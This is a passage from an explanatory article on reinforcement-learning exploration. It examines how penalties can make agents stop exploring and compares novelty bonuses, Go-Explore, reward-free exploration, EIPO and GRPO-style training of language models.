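| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

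With the penalty and no bonus, every network ended with a success rate of 0.00. The typical agent didn't fall at all and used up all 128 steps. It still moved, since its choices remained quite random, but only where moving carried no penalty.

Such a small penalty probably had such a large effect because untrained agents fall so often. From most cells on the path, only two of the four moves stay on it, so an agent that moves at random should fall on roughly half its steps. In a full episode that is about 64 falls, for a total penalty of 0.5. To offset this, the agent would have to reach the goal in half its episodes, and an untrained agent succeeds far less often. GatedDeltaNet, once trained with NovelD, fell only 6.7 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05. The penalty therefore makes little difference to a skilled agent, but an untrained agent loses much more than it gains and can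 avoid the whole loss by standing still.

In another version, a reward of +0.1/128 each time the agent re-entered a cell it had already visited also stopped agents from looking for the path. Even if an agent collected this reward forever, the discounted total would be only about 0.16, much less than the 1 for reaching the goal. Yet without a bonus, the success rates of the networks with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. An agent that gets a slightly higher reward for familiar cells behaves much like one that gets a slightly larger penalty for unfamiliar cells, as one would expect if only the differences between rewards matter.

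### Two bonuses that restart every episode

Both bonuses reward an agent for seeing things it has not yet seen in the current episode. This suits a maze whose path keeps changing, because a cell the agent has entered thousands of times in earlier episodes may still need testing in this one.

Henaff and colleagues introduced E3B in 2022. Its bonus for an observation o is

b = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o).

φ(o) is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to describe the observation. The network learns these descriptions by working out, from one observation and the next, which action the agent took, so they tend to capture what the agent can influence. C is a matrix that adds up φφᵀ over the observations so far in the episode, plus a constant on its diagonal. The bonus is small when the new description resembles earlier ones and large when it points in a new direction.

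In the simplest case, each cell has its own entry in φ and the constant is 1. The bonus is then 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier visits to that cell in the episode. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, ½ on the second and ⅓ on the third, and N resets to 0 when the next episode begins.

NovelD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, pays

b = max[w(o′) − αw(o), 0] on the first visit to o′ in the episode, and 0 on later visits.

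Here o is the observation before the step, o′ is the one after it, and w is the RND error, which declines over the agent's whole lifetime. The constant α sets how much of the old observation's novelty is subtracted from the new one's. If α is 0.5 and the agent moves from a familiar cell with w = 0.2 to an unfamiliar one with w = 1, the bonus is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Going back gives no bonus, because 0.2 − 0.5 is negative, and neither does entering the unfamiliar cell a second time in the same episode.

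Malegaonkar and colleagues multiplied each bonus by 0.03 and added it to the reward. With either bonus, the success of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered from 0.00 to between 0.55 and 0.59, about the same as with a bonus and no penalty. Neither bonus is potential-based, so neither is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. When the task reward already included 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, adding E3B reduced RetNet's success from 0.75 to 0.61. In a brief test without the penalty, with one run for each of two networks, raising the multiplier from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success to zero.

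How much an agent gained from its extra falls depended on its memory. At the end of training with E3B and the penalty, GRU, which had the weaker memory, fell 14 times per episode and reached the goal 22% of the time, while GatedDeltaNet fell 7 times and reached it 63% of the time. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus exposes an agent to useful experience, but that the agent needs memory to turn that experience into reward.

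### Whether the bonus outbid the penalty

Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus works by breaking the agent's stagnation and doesn't need to be larger than the penalty. Over training, E3B's bonus averaged 0.0203 per step, or 2.6 times the penalty for a fall, while NovelD's averaged only 0.0023, or 0.3 times the penalty. GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with both.

The averages don't support that conclusion, because NovelD gives a bonus only on first visits, and only when the new observation is sufficiently more novel than the last. An average bonus of 0.3 times the penalty per step adds up to about 0.29 over a full episode of 128 steps, equal to 37 penalties. If NovelD gives fewer than 37 bonuses in such an episode, they are larger on average than the penalty.

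It probably makes fewer. The grid has 49 cells, and an agent that falls about seven times and otherwise keeps to the path will enter far fewer than that. If it collected the bonus on 15 steps, each payment would average about 0.019, or 2.5 times the penalty. (This assumes that each cell produces one image. If the red crosses or other marks make the same cell look new again, there could be more payments, each of them smaller.)

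The way the researchers scaled the bonus also suggests that it was uneven. They divided it by a running estimate of its standard deviation before multiplying by 0.03. If their logs record the bonus after this division, its standard deviation should be near 1, while its average was only 0.075. A bonus that can't be negative can have such a low average and wide spread only if it is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. A separate figure for first visits would show whether the bonus was uneven, but the researchers don't report one.

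An agent learns from totals, so it is better to compare the bonus and the penalty over a whole episode than to use the average bonus per visit. The penalty applies only to falls, and GatedDeltaNet's 6.7 falls with NovelD added up to a penalty of about 0.05 per episode. The bonus over a full episode was about 0.29, more than five times as much. If episodes lasted only half as long because the agent reached the goal, the bonus would still be almost three times the penalties. These figures are rough because they combine averages over all of training with falls counted at the end, but they suggest that NovelD's bonus exceeded the penalties over an episode.

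Malegaonkar and colleagues also consider when each agent first reached the goal, listing three runs per condition for GRU and GatedDeltaNet. Agents with a penalty and no bonus never reached it in any of their six runs, whereas agents with a bonus reached it within 10,000 steps in all twelve of theirs. The researchers infer that the agents without a bonus never experienced the +1 reward and so could not learn from it.

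The dates of those first successes are a problem for this argument. Each agent practised in 16 copies of the maze at once and took 512 steps in each, a total of 8,192, before it updated its policy for the first time. Eleven of the twelve first successes came before that point. A bonus can't change what an agent does until the agent has learned from it, so these successes must have come from untrained agents moving more or less at random. Agents without a bonus start in the same condition and should have reached the goal about as often. (If the list counts steps in each copy separately, the first update comes at step 512, and five of the twelve successes still precede it.)

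The version with neither penalty nor bonus raises the same doubt. Agents with a memory met the goal often enough in that version to learn to reach it in 14% to 20% of episodes. It seems more likely that agents in the penalty version also reached the goal a few times early on, but that the penalties from their many falls outweighed the rewards from those few successes. In that case, like the simple agents in Pitfall!, they stood still because they expected a net loss from trying.

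The idea that a novelty bonus breaks stagnation is partly right. The bonus doesn't have to offset the penalty for every fall forever. It only has to keep the agent moving until the agent is good enough for the goal reward to outweigh the penalties. GatedDeltaNet with NovelD got there by the end of training, when it reached the goal in about 66% of episodes. Before discounting, the reward for this was far larger than its 0.05 in penalties.

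A direct test would keep every bonus below 1/128, or hold the bonus fixed and raise the penalty until agents stopped moving again. Malegaonkar and colleagues did try smaller multipliers for E3B, down to 0.003, which would make its average bonus about a quarter of the penalty. But they tested these only in the version without a penalty.

### Why a penalty on every move did less harm

In a second task, MemoryS13, a similar penalty did not make agents stand still. The agent starts near an object such as a key or a ball, walks down a corridor to a junction, and must choose the matching object there. It sees only the 3 × 3 cells in front of it, so it has to go and look at the first object before walking down the corridor. Guessing gives a success rate of 0.50. An episode lasts up to 845 steps, and in the penalty version each move has a penalty of 1/845.

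Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50 whether or not moves were penalized. The penalty lowered GatedDeltaNet's score from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2's from 0.86 to 0.79, both small changes given how much the runs varied. With both a bonus and the penalty, every network with memory scored at least 0.84.

Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a place where the agent can stay without penalty. But their own appendix contradicts this, describing one of the agent's seven actions, "done", as a "zero-cost sanctuary". An agent that chose it at every step would get exactly 0, like the frozen agents in the maze.

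The better explanation is that in MemoryS13, even an agent that has learned very little gains on average by trying. If it walks to the junction in 20 moves and picks an object at random, it loses 20/845, or 0.02, for an even chance of winning 1. It could wander for more than 400 moves before its guess stopped being worthwhile. In the maze, a beginner has no comparable way to win, because it has to get every step of a hidden path right.

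MemoryS13 and the maze also penalize different actions. In MemoryS13, going to look at the first object carries the same penalty per move as walking to the junction, so the agent avoids only a few moves' penalty by skipping it. In the maze, steps along the known part of the path carry no penalty, and the agent is penalized only when it tests a cell that turns out to be wrong. The penalty therefore falls on exploration, and an agent that has learned nothing yet can avoid it completely by never testing another cell.

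## Designs that do more than add novelty to reward

A novelty bonus got agents moving again in the hidden-path maze, but only when it was about the right size. Other designs avoid using one fixed sum of novelty and reward by leaving out the task's reward while the agent explores, training separate policies for exploring and for earning reward, or changing the weight on novelty during training.

An example can show how these designs differ. An agent starts in a hall, where it can stay forever for a reward of 0. A ten-step corridor leads to a room it has never seen, and each step along the corridor has a reward of −0.1. The room is either empty or holds a treasure with a reward of 3, so without discounting, the total reward for the trip is either −1 or +2.

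Suppose the room's novelty earns a bonus of 1.5 on the first visit, and on later visits the bonus is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of visits so far, including the current one. An agent that adds the bonus to its reward, and can anticipate both, visits an empty room twice. It doesn't go a third time because the bonus would be 0.87, which is less than the penalty. If the bonus had started at 0.9, the agent would never have entered the room and would have missed any treasure there.

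### Selecting for novelty alone

Novelty search drops the task's reward entirely. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, applied it to evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Their program keeps a population of neural networks, each of which controls a simulated robot for a fixed time, and breeds new networks from those with the highest scores. In most programs of this kind, the score measures progress towards a goal. In novelty search, it measures how much a robot's behaviour differs from what other robots have done:

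ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here x is the robot's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to x among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.

In the corridor, we can describe each robot's behaviour by its final distance from the hall. Suppose four robots finish 0, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the hall, and a fifth finishes 6 steps away. If k is 3, the fifth robot's nearest neighbours are 4, 5 and 6 steps from it, so it scores the average, 5. The robot at step 1 scores only 1. The fifth robot's network is therefore the most likely to breed, even though its task reward is −0.6. The same would be true if its task reward were −600, because the score doesn't include the penalty.

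Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection in two mazes. Ordinary selection gave robots higher scores for finishing closer to the goal, and both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the harder maze, robots had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal, so the right route was aversive in the sense used here. Each method had 40 runs, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 runs, compared with 3 for ordinary selection and 4 for choosing parents at random.

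Novelty search worked partly because the maze's outer walls limited where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for ordinary selection. A robot could do something new by wandering across the empty space outside. The same could happen in the corridor example if the hall had a second door onto an open field.

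The results also depend on how the designer describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. If we described the corridor robots only by their total reward, a robot could score highly for receiving a punishment that no other robot had received.

Novelty search keeps favouring whatever is new, whether or not it helps with the task, so nothing brings the robots back to the hall if the room turns out to be empty. The designer has to check each robot against the goal and stop the search when one succeeds.

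### Exploring first and counting the penalties later

A designer can instead ignore penalties for a while and restore them later. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. If its reward includes a penalty for damage to itself, the robot may learn not to explore.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. It groups similar screens into "cells", and stores a route and a score for each one. It then repeats four steps:

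1. It picks a cell from the archive, usually favouring cells that look promising, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. It takes up to 100 mostly random actions from there.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has found a better route to a known cell, meaning one with a higher score or an equally good but shorter one, it replaces the old route.

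Suppose the agent first gets four steps into the corridor. The archive records that place with a score of −0.4. On a later round, the agent can start from there and get to step eight, and eventually it reaches the room. The penalties affect which of two routes to the same place the archive keeps, but they never remove a place from it.

Ecoffet and colleagues give two reasons why this may work better than a novelty bonus. One, which they call "derailment", is that an agent that sometimes acts at random will often fail to repeat a long route back to the place where it would explore. If each step has a 10% chance of being random, the agent completes a ten-step route without a random action 35% of the time, but a 100-step route only about once in 38,000 attempts.

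The other problem is "detachment", where the agent uses up the novelty along a route, explores elsewhere, and then has no bonus to lead it back. Penalties make this worse because, unlike the bonus, they don't fade. If the agent has used up the novelty of the first half of the corridor, it must take a penalty of 0.5 before it reaches anything new.

The second phase instead trains an agent on task reward. The best recorded route is only a list of actions, which would fail if the game varied slightly, so Ecoffet and colleagues use it to train a policy that can cope with variation. The agent starts near the end of the route and learns to score at least as well as the recording does from there. They then move the starting point back, a little at a time, to the beginning.

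If the room holds the treasure, the new agent starts beside it and learns about the reward of 3 before it has to take most of the penalties. An ordinary agent in Pitfall! meets the penalties first. If the room is empty, the best route in the archive never leaves the hall, so the final agent stays there.

Even without the influence of penalties, the 2019 version of Go-Explore found no treasure in Pitfall! and reached 22 of the game's 255 rooms when it used only shrunken screen images. Ecoffet and colleagues think this was because many different situations look almost the same, so the archive treated them as one cell. When they also gave the archive the agent's position and room number, Go-Explore reached every room, and the final agents averaged 59,494 points.

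In Montezuma's Revenge, the final agents averaged 43,763 points without such information and 666,474 with it. The best earlier agents with novelty bonuses averaged about 11,500.

In the follow-up, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the program adjusted how it shrank the screens as it explored. Without information specific to the game, the final agents now scored 6,954 in Pitfall!, slightly above the human average of 6,463. Go-Explore also learned to put an object on a shelf with a robot arm. An agent with a bonus based on visit counts found no reward in a billion frames of that task, even though it used the same description of the arm's situation.

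In 2025, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune presented Intelligent Go-Explore, which keeps Go-Explore's archive but uses a large language model to choose which state to return to and what to try there.

Go-Explore's main limitation is that it works best with a simulator that can restore a saved state. If the agent must start from the end of the corridor 50 times to search the room properly, saved states let it take the corridor's penalty only once. Walking there each time would incur the penalty 50 times, for a total of −50. The method can also find routes that work only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a busy highway that an agent can learn to cross on foot if the cars always move in the same way. No policy could follow that route reliably in real traffic, but Go-Explore would have kept it in the archive instead of a longer, safe detour over a bridge.

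Go-Explore isn't guaranteed to find the treasure. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for a more idealised setting, with a limited number of states and episodes of fixed length. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It is then given a reward function and must work out a good policy from the data it has already collected. After enough exploration, it can very probably find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but it also covers penalties, because rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the best policy when every episode has the same length.

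To explore, the agent creates a task for each state and time step, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It uses an existing algorithm to learn a policy for each task, then collects data by following policies chosen at random from this set. It can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the expected total reward.

In the corridor, one of these tasks is to be in the room after ten steps, so the agent learns to go there. Once it knows the real rewards, it can calculate from the same data that it should go back for the treasure, or stay in the hall if the room is empty.

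Exploration takes longer when the agent doesn't know the reward function. If it knows the function in advance, the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to the number of states. Otherwise, the number grows with the square of the number of states, so an agent with 1,000 states needs roughly 1,000 times as many episodes as it would if it knew the function. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this extra factor, although *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reduced the total with a simpler algorithm. The extra exploration is easier to justify if designers want to try many reward functions, because they can use the same data for all of them.

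### Curious and greedy policies side by side

An agent that explores only at the start may stop too soon, so some designs keep curiosity and task reward separate throughout training. Burda and colleagues' RND agent estimates two values, one for task reward and one for novelty, and learns from their weighted sum. Splitting the estimate has no effect by itself. If the corridor is worth −1 in task reward and 1.5 in novelty, the agent enters it, as it would with a single estimate of 0.5.

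The split lets the designer treat the two kinds of reward differently. Burda and colleagues discounted novelty more steeply than points. They also continued the novelty estimate past the end of a game, but stopped the points estimate there.

Suppose the unseen room contains a trap that ends the game but has no penalty. If only novelty in the current game counts, an agent that enters the trap loses everything new it could still have found in that game. If novelty in later games also counts, the agent loses only the time it takes to get back from the start, so it is more willing to risk the trap.

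Burda and colleagues saw their agent seek out danger in Montezuma's Revenge. After it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and passing between laser gates. They suggested that dangerous states stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the agent had little experience of them.

Never Give Up, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, trains a family of policies in one neural network. Each policy maximises task reward plus β times novelty, with its own β between 0 and 0.3. Suppose the trip along the corridor has a novelty of 5. This adds 1.5 to the reward for the policy with β at 0.3, which makes the trip, but only 0.5 for a policy with β at 0.1, which stays in the hall.

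The greedy policy, with β at 0, also stays at first. But all the policies learn from the same experience, so if a curious policy finds the treasure, the greedy one can learn that the trip is worth 2. If the room is empty, the greedy policy never has to go there. Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall! without demonstrations.

Agent57, from the same group, uses separate networks to estimate the values of task reward and novelty. It chooses a policy for each game based on recent scores. If the room is empty, curious policies score −1 and greedy ones 0, so the agent mostly uses greedy policies and occasionally tries the others. Agent57 scored about 18,700 in Pitfall! and beat the human benchmark in all 57 standard Atari games. However, Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests were mostly deterministic, and therefore easier than theirs. Agent57 also needed nearly 80 billion frames of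 play, which a successor from 2022 reduced by a factor of about 200.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) uses only two policies. An exploration policy learns from task reward plus a novelty bonus and collects all the data. An exploitation policy learns from the same data using only the task reward. In the corridor, the exploration policy takes the penalties, while the exploitation policy learns to go only if there is treasure.

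One of their tests, Hallway, has small penalties like those in the corridor. The agent gets −0.01 each time it moves right or stays where it is, and nothing for moving left. It gets +1 for reaching a goal to its right, and another +1 for every ten steps it stays there. In the version with the goal 30 steps away at the end of the hallway, they compared three ways of training the same kind of agent:

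| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| One policy, no bonus | 0.28 |
| One policy, with a bonus based on visit counts | −0.33 |
| Separate policies, with the same bonus | 0.55 |

These scores are averages over all of training in five runs. The agent with one policy and a bonus did worse than an agent that always moved left, which would have scored 0. The same bonus helped the agent with separate policies.

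Separate policies did not always do better. When Schäfer and colleagues used a bonus based on prediction error, separate policies scored 0.52 in the same task, compared with 1.16 for a single policy. A decoupled version that used DQN averaged below zero in almost every Hallway task.

Schäfer and colleagues think the main problem is that the exploitation policy learns from actions it would not have chosen. The actor-critic versions correct for this by multiplying each recorded action's effect on learning by the exploitation policy's probability of taking it, divided by the exploration policy's probability. If the exploitation policy would take an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it only 1% of the time, the action's effect is multiplied by 90. A few rare actions can then dominate the learning. Adding a penalty for differences between the two policies made training more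 stable.

They also trained the exploration policy on novelty alone, so task penalties had no effect on where it went. DeepSea is a grid where the agent must move right at every step to reach the goal and receives a tiny penalty each time. The exploitation policy learned this task even though the exploration policy that gathered its data never scored well.

### Letting the task limit the novelty

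Separate policies protect the final agent from a bad bonus, but the exploration policy can still waste time on novelty that doesn't help with the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the weight on novelty to prevent this. Its method, EIPO, starts from the constraint that the agent's task reward must equal that of the best possible policy. Within that constraint, the agent should collect as much reward and novelty as it can.

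If the agent followed this constraint exactly, novelty could only decide between policies that earned the same task reward, so it could never outweigh a punishment. If the room were empty, any trip along the corridor would lower the task reward below 0, and the constraint would forbid it. If the room held the treasure, the trip would be the best policy even without counting novelty.

In practice, the agent doesn't know the best possible task reward. EIPO instead compares a mixed policy, which values both reward and novelty, with a second policy that values only the task's reward. The mixed policy maximises

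(1 + α) × task reward + novelty reward.

After each round of training the mixed policy, the algorithm estimates how much more task reward that policy earns than the task-only policy. It multiplies this difference by a step size and subtracts the result from α, which cannot go below 0. If pursuing novelty reduces task reward, the difference is negative and α rises, which gives task reward more weight.

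Suppose the room is empty of treasure but something in it keeps changing, so the novelty bonus is always 1.5. An agent that adds a fixed bonus to its reward would keep going there forever. With EIPO, if α starts at 0, the trip is first worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to the mixed policy. The task-only policy stays in the hall and earns 0, so the difference in task reward is −1. If the step size is 0.1, α rises by 0.1 each round. After five rounds it reaches 0.5, and the trip is worth 1.5 × (−1) + 1.5 = 0. Any further rise keeps the agent in the hall. (The real algorithm estimates the difference less directly, so the adjustment would not be this regular.)

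If there is treasure, the mixed policy earns 2 while the task-only policy still earns 0, and α stays at 0 until the task-only policy also learns to collect the treasure.

Chen and colleagues built a similar test, with a reward at the top of a map and dots that changed position in a corridor at the bottom. The dots distracted an agent with an ordinary RND bonus, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both.

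They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. An agent with an RND bonus outscored one with no bonus with a probability of 0.49, so adding the novelty bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO outscored the agent with no bonus with a probability of 0.65, and outscored a method that steadily reduced the bonus during training with a probability of 0.59.

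They also tested a version of Schäfer and colleagues' decoupled method that kept the two policies close together. In the games where an RND bonus helped, this version averaged 1.5 on a scale based on the scores of an agent with no bonus, against 385 for RND and 436 for EIPO. The difference between RND and EIPO is well within the uncertainty, but the decoupled version clearly lost most of the benefit, possibly because a curious policy can't go far if it must stay close to a task policy that has not found any reward.

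EIPO's gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with another novelty bonus. Their tests show that the method can control distraction, but they don't show how large a penalty an agent would accept before α stopped it, because they didn't vary the size of a penalty.

### If novelty is a reward, does it override anything?

One could object that an intrinsic reward is still a reward, so an agent that enters the corridor for a bonus is only maximising its total reward.

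Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe a model that supports this view. In this model, rewards are events in the environment, while reward signals are internal to the agent. Researchers usually call the signal "reward". Part of the agent can compute this signal from both the task and novelty, and the learning procedure then maximises it.

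The objection is correct about the total signal, but it would be correct whatever the agent did. The same was true of the volunteer who pressed the shock button. If we measure only task reward, novelty overrides a penalty when it leads the agent to accept less task reward than it could have had.

An agent acts on a novelty reward without expecting any later benefit, though curiosity might still help with the task in the long run. Aubret and colleagues mention the idea that evolution favoured curiosity because it helps animals acquire skills that are useful later. This could explain why a designer would add a novelty reward.

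Not all the designs use novelty as a reward. In the 2019 version of Go-Explore, the exploring agent has no learned policy and maximises nothing, but takes random actions from places selected from an archive. Reward-free exploration does use rewards, despite its name. Jin and colleagues' agent gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching a chosen state, and *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls its version an "exploration-driven reward function". Amin and colleagues use "reward-free" for methods that ignore the task's reward when choosing how to explore.

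A more informative question is whether the penalty affects exploration at all. We can test this by raising the corridor's total penalty from 1 to 100 and keeping everything else the same.

| Design | Explores the corridor at −1? | Explores the corridor at −100? | Final behaviour if the room is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading bonus added to reward | Yes, twice | No | Stays in the hall |
| Novelty search | Yes | Yes | Keeps looking for something new |
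| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | Stays in the hall |
| Reward-free exploration | Yes | Yes | Stays in the hall |
| Never Give Up | Its most curious policies do | No | Greedy policy stays in the hall |
| Separate policies, exploring for novelty alone | Yes | Yes | Exploitation policy stays in the hall |
| EIPO | Yes, until α rises | No | Stays in the hall |

The table assumes that each agent can anticipate its rewards and that training succeeds. In the designs that stop at −100, a large enough punishment outweighs novelty. In the others, the punishment does not affect exploration, however large it is.

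Ignoring the penalty helps if the room might hold a treasure worth 200. Only the designs that still explore at −100 would find it, and all of these except novelty search can then train a final agent that goes back only if the trip is worthwhile. In a simulator, the −100 is only a recorded number until that training begins. A physical robot would be damaged each time it explored the corridor, even if its final policy never went there again.

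## Language models trained by reinforcement: answers that are never tried

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token a probability of coming next and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the final answer. The model is the agent, its probabilities are its policy, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of each answer.

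A language model trained by reinforcement explores only by drawing tokens at random, and training makes it draw unusual ones less and less often. This limits its exploration even though a wrong answer does no damage.

### Scoring answers against each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek later used for its reasoning model R1. It works as follows:

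1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

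Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original probabilities.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong answers −0.58. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the mean drops to −0.5 and the standard deviation doubles, but the advantages stay the same. When only two scores are possible, neither the sign nor the size of the punishment affects the advantages, so they would be the same even if wrong answers scored −100.

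The size of the punishment does matter if there is a third score. Suppose one answer is right and scores 1, six are wrong and score 0, and one breaks a rule and scores −100. The advantages are 0.40, 0.37 and −2.65. Training pushes the wrong answers up almost as much as the right one, because the large punishment accounts for most of the standard deviation.

### When all eight answers fail

If all eight answers fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.) The reward then produces no update, whether a failure scores 0 or −1. Since failing doesn't make those eight answers less likely, the model will probably write similar ones next time. In contrast, the agent with optimistic starting estimates moved on to an untried action each time a reward fell short of its estimate.

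Suppose an approach would work, but the model takes it with a probability of only 0.001. The chance that it appears in a group of eight answers is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) ran training that covered each of 7,500 questions about 24 times, which comes to 191 answers per question. If the approach's probability stayed at 0.001 throughout, the chance of it appearing even once would be only 17%.

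If a right answer did appear and was the only success in its group of eight, its advantage would be 2.65, the highest possible in a group that size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges updates when nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed. A single right answer could therefore change the model a lot, but the model may never produce one.

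*DAPO* (2025) discards groups that give no update and samples more questions until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this method is most likely to discard the hardest questions, and instead adapts the number of answers to each question. That helps with moderately hard questions, but the model would need to write 693 answers to have an even chance of using an approach with a probability of 0.001 at least once.

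### How training narrows the model

Researchers measure the variety in a model's output by its entropy, the average surprise in its next token. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives two tokens an even chance has an entropy of 0.69 at that position. If it favours one of them by 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.06. Entropy often falls sharply during training, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that this "entropy collapse" can stop a model from finding new lines of reasoning. In one training run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

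Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how this happens for a single token in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model draws the first, and the answer is right. The update then changes the tokens' logits, the internal scores that determine their probabilities, in proportion to +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The other two tokens become less likely even though the model didn't try them and they might have worked just as well.

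This resembles the hot stove effect, since the model can't learn the value of an option it has stopped sampling. But a language model can abandon an approach just because another one succeeded, whereas the hot stove learner gives up on an option only after at least one bad result.

The narrowing also spreads to questions the model has never solved, even though the reward gives it no update on them. Song and colleagues found that the trained model gave fewer different answers to these questions than the original model did. They think that as the model comes to give fewer different answers to the questions it can solve, it does the same on the others. With the same number of attempts, the trained model solved questions faster at first, but the original eventually solved more of them.

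Some of this loss comes with the improvement in accuracy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a·eᴴ + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy is 0. If the formula applied to the search agent, the agent would have made about 65% of its possible improvement by step 250.

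### Learning only from failures

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens if a model learns only from its wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem, scoring +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. One version learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones. They didn't subtract the mean from the scores, because each version learned from identical scores, which would all have become zero.

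The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 1 or 256 tries. AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
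| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from failures worked almost as well as GRPO on one try, and it kept the original model's success rate over 256 tries. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap there between 50.0 and 53.3 is a single problem.)

The update after a failure reverses the signs in the three-token example, giving −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The failed token loses probability and the alternatives gain it. Unlike in GRPO, a score of −1 has this effect even if all eight answers fail. The effect is similar to optimism, because a failure makes whatever the model hasn't just tried look better by comparison.

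But most of the probability goes to tokens the model already favours. A token with a probability of 0.001 would gain only 0.0006, which is 300 times less than the token with a probability of 0.3 would gain. The method is therefore better at promoting a model's second choice than at finding something the model almost never does.

Another of their experiments fits this reading. Qwen3-4B solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems on one try in its "thinking" mode. After training only on wrong answers with that mode switched off, it solved 94.0%, so it had probably recovered an ability it already had. Training only on right answers didn't improve the model.

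Zhu and colleagues found that a model's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates when it learned only from failures, but not when they kept a small weight on right answers.

A more familiar way to preserve variety is to reward entropy directly. *PAEC* (2026) argues that doing this at every position is inefficient, because it also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense. Its method encourages entropy mainly at positions where the choice of token is likely to change the reasoning that follows.

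### Rewards for new answers

Song and colleagues rewarded new final answers when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on MATH and on 3,840 questions from the DAPO collection. Almost every piece of reasoning is unique, so counting whole pieces would not help. But the original models gave, on average, fewer than 50 different final answers to a question, so the researchers could use an ordinary count bonus, c/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. They set c to 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen.

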